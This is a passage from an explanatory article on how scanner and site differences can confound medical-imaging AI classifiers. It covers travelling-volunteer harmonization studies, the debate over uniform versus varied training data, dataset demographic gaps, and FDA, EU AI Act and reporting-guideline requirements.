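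The log can also help explain odd results later. The ABCD Study warns users that a scanner service problem affected some of one site's data before August 2018, and identifies the machine by its serial number. It also accidentally left anatomical scans from 889 sessions, all from Siemens scanners with one software version, out of part of a data release. In a confounded dataset, a gap like that could become a cue.

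### Volunteers who visit every site

Scanning the same people at several sites helps show how much of a difference between sites comes from the scanners and how much from the people each site recruits. Suppose a brain region is 2.60 mm thick on average at site A and 2.45 mm at site B. If the region measures 0.10 mm thicker at A in volunteers scanned at both sites, the scanners account for about 0.10 mm of the gap, and differences between the people recruited account for the other 0.05 mm.

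Yamashita, Yahata and colleagues (2019), in *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites*, did this on a large scale. They sent nine healthy men to 12 Japanese sites for a total of 411 scanning sessions. They combined these with scans of psychiatric patients and healthy people from some of the same sites, and fitted a model to each of 35,778 connections between brain regions:

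connection strength = overall average + scanner effect + recruitment effect + disorder effect + individual difference + noise

Most of the sites followed a unified protocol, although some couldn't match every setting. The travelling volunteers were the same people at every site, so their scans show the scanner effect without a recruitment effect. Both effects were at least as large as the effects of the psychiatric disorders.

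Yamashita and colleagues then developed a correction that leaves the differences between people alone, but it reduced the scanner effect by only 29 per cent. All nine volunteers were men aged 24 to 32, and a scanner may affect images of an older or diseased brain differently. The estimates of the scanner effect also become outdated when a site upgrades its scanner.

Each volunteer doesn't have to visit every site. *Traveling Subject-Informed Harmonization Increases Reliability of Brain Diffusion Tensor and Neurite Mapping* describes a project in which 75 people each visited only five or six of 13 sites. This took about 450 scans, whereas sending everyone to every site would have taken 975.

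### Uniform or deliberately varied data?

Researchers disagree about how uniform training images should be. Some want them as uniform as possible, because a model can't learn a false cue from a difference that doesn't exist. Others argue that a model trained on uniform images will fail on ordinary hospital images, and that it is safer to use many scanners and settings, spread evenly across diagnoses.

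Some evidence suggests that shared protocols reduce the problem. According to *Transfer learning by feature-space transformation*, ADNI images from many scanners look much more alike than images from two scanners with different protocols in a Dutch study. *MRI-based Alzheimer's disease prediction via distilling the knowledge in multi-modal data* (2021) reports that correcting ADNI scans for the scanner hardly changed how well six models predicted which people with mild memory problems would develop dementia. One model's AUROC went from 0.828 to 0.822 and another's stayed at 0.924. *Educational disparities in brain health and dementia* pooled scans from 16 scanner models that followed ADNI protocols, and the scanner model did not affect how well the researchers could classify diseases. The classifiers may have relied little on the scanner, though the correction in the 2021 study may also have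 left part of the scanner's signal in place.

Evidence that uniform data improve accuracy is weaker. *SF2Former* (2023) reports that a network detected amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nerves that control movement, more accurately in scans from one centre than in a similar number from six. But the two single-centre groups had only 35 and 81 people. Tao and colleagues classified attention deficit disorder less accurately when they pooled two sites (61 per cent) than within either site alone (77 and 72 per cent). But about 73 per cent of the people at those sites were healthy, so a classifier that always answered "healthy" would have been about as accurate as the single-site ones.

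Classifiers trained on standardised scans can still do worse at a new site, which is the argument for training on varied scans. Glocker and colleagues trained a classifier on rescaled brains from UK Biobank, and it correctly identified the sex of people in a second study only 62 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for a classifier trained within that study. The UK Biobank classifier had no scanner shortcut to learn, and neither did the networks that Biondetti and colleagues trained only on General Electric scans, but both did worse on another scanner.

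Training on data from a moderate variety of sites may not be enough. *MRIQC* describes a classifier that judges whether an MRI scan is usable. Its developers trained it on data from 17 sites, but tests on two new scanners showed that it was still partly fitted to those sites. They expect data from more sites to help. Yamashita and colleagues also recommend using many sites, because each one seemed to recruit from a different part of the population.

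The two sides worry about different failures, and a study can guard against both by using a variety of scanners and imaging both diseased and healthy people on each one. This seems the better choice for software that many hospitals will use. Uniform images make more sense in a drug trial meant to detect small changes in each patient, because extra variation could hide those changes. Augmentation can add some variety artificially, but only in the properties that researchers think to vary.

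### When a protocol is out of reach

A protocol can't change images that already exist. Researchers who use an old archive can only choose among its scans, and the records may not show which ones came before a scanner upgrade. If one scanner imaged every diseased patient in the archive, the researchers would need new scans of healthy people from the same machine, which is possible only if the hospital still has it and hasn't changed it.

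Rare diseases make it hard to limit the number of scanners. If a disease affects one person in 100,000, a hospital that serves 500,000 people has about five patients with it. A study of 100 patients would need about 20 such hospitals, each with its own equipment. Scanning a few comparison patients on the same machine at each hospital, in the same months, would do more to prevent confounding than collecting all the healthy scans at one large centre.

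Standardisation also costs money. ADNI approves specific scanners in advance and pays sites for scans made on those machines, according to *Apolipoprotein E ε4 Allele-Based Differences in Brain Volumes*. A hospital with an older scanner, or without staff to run the checks, may be unable to join such a project. Its patients will then be missing from the training data, even though the finished software may be used on them.

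As a result, a few datasets can dominate a field. *Geographic and demographic gaps in publicly available Alzheimer's disease datasets* (Singhal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 255 studies that applied AI to brain images, about 71 per cent of which used ADNI. Singhal and colleagues found 24 publicly accessible Alzheimer's datasets, mostly from North America and Europe. In nine of them, more than 80 per cent of participants were White. A model could do well across all of ADNI's scanners and still fail at a hospital unlike those that took part in ADNI.

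### What regulators and reporting guidelines ask for

In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten non-binding guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. Under these principles, developers should keep training and test data independent, and consider whether shared patients, sites or acquisition methods could link the two. They should also test devices under clinically relevant conditions and consider possible confounding. In separate guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in radiology images, the FDA recommends that companies describe the imaging hardware used to collect their data and, where appropriate, report results separately for each imaging protocol.

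The EU AI Act of 2024 classifies AI medical devices as high-risk if an outside body has to assess them before sale. Under Article 10, developers of high-risk systems must keep track of where their data came from and how they collected them, and look for biases that could affect people's health. The data must be sufficiently representative and take account of the setting where the system will be used. The article doesn't mention scanners, but a hospital's equipment is arguably part of that setting. These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The Act as adopted starts them in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date by up to a year.

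The 2024 update of CLAIM, a reporting checklist for AI in medical imaging, has a separate item for the image acquisition protocol. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting guideline for prediction models, covers the number and location of the centres and any differences in performance between them. A paper could follow both and still not report how many diseased and healthy people each scanner imaged, and a reader would need those counts to calculate φ.
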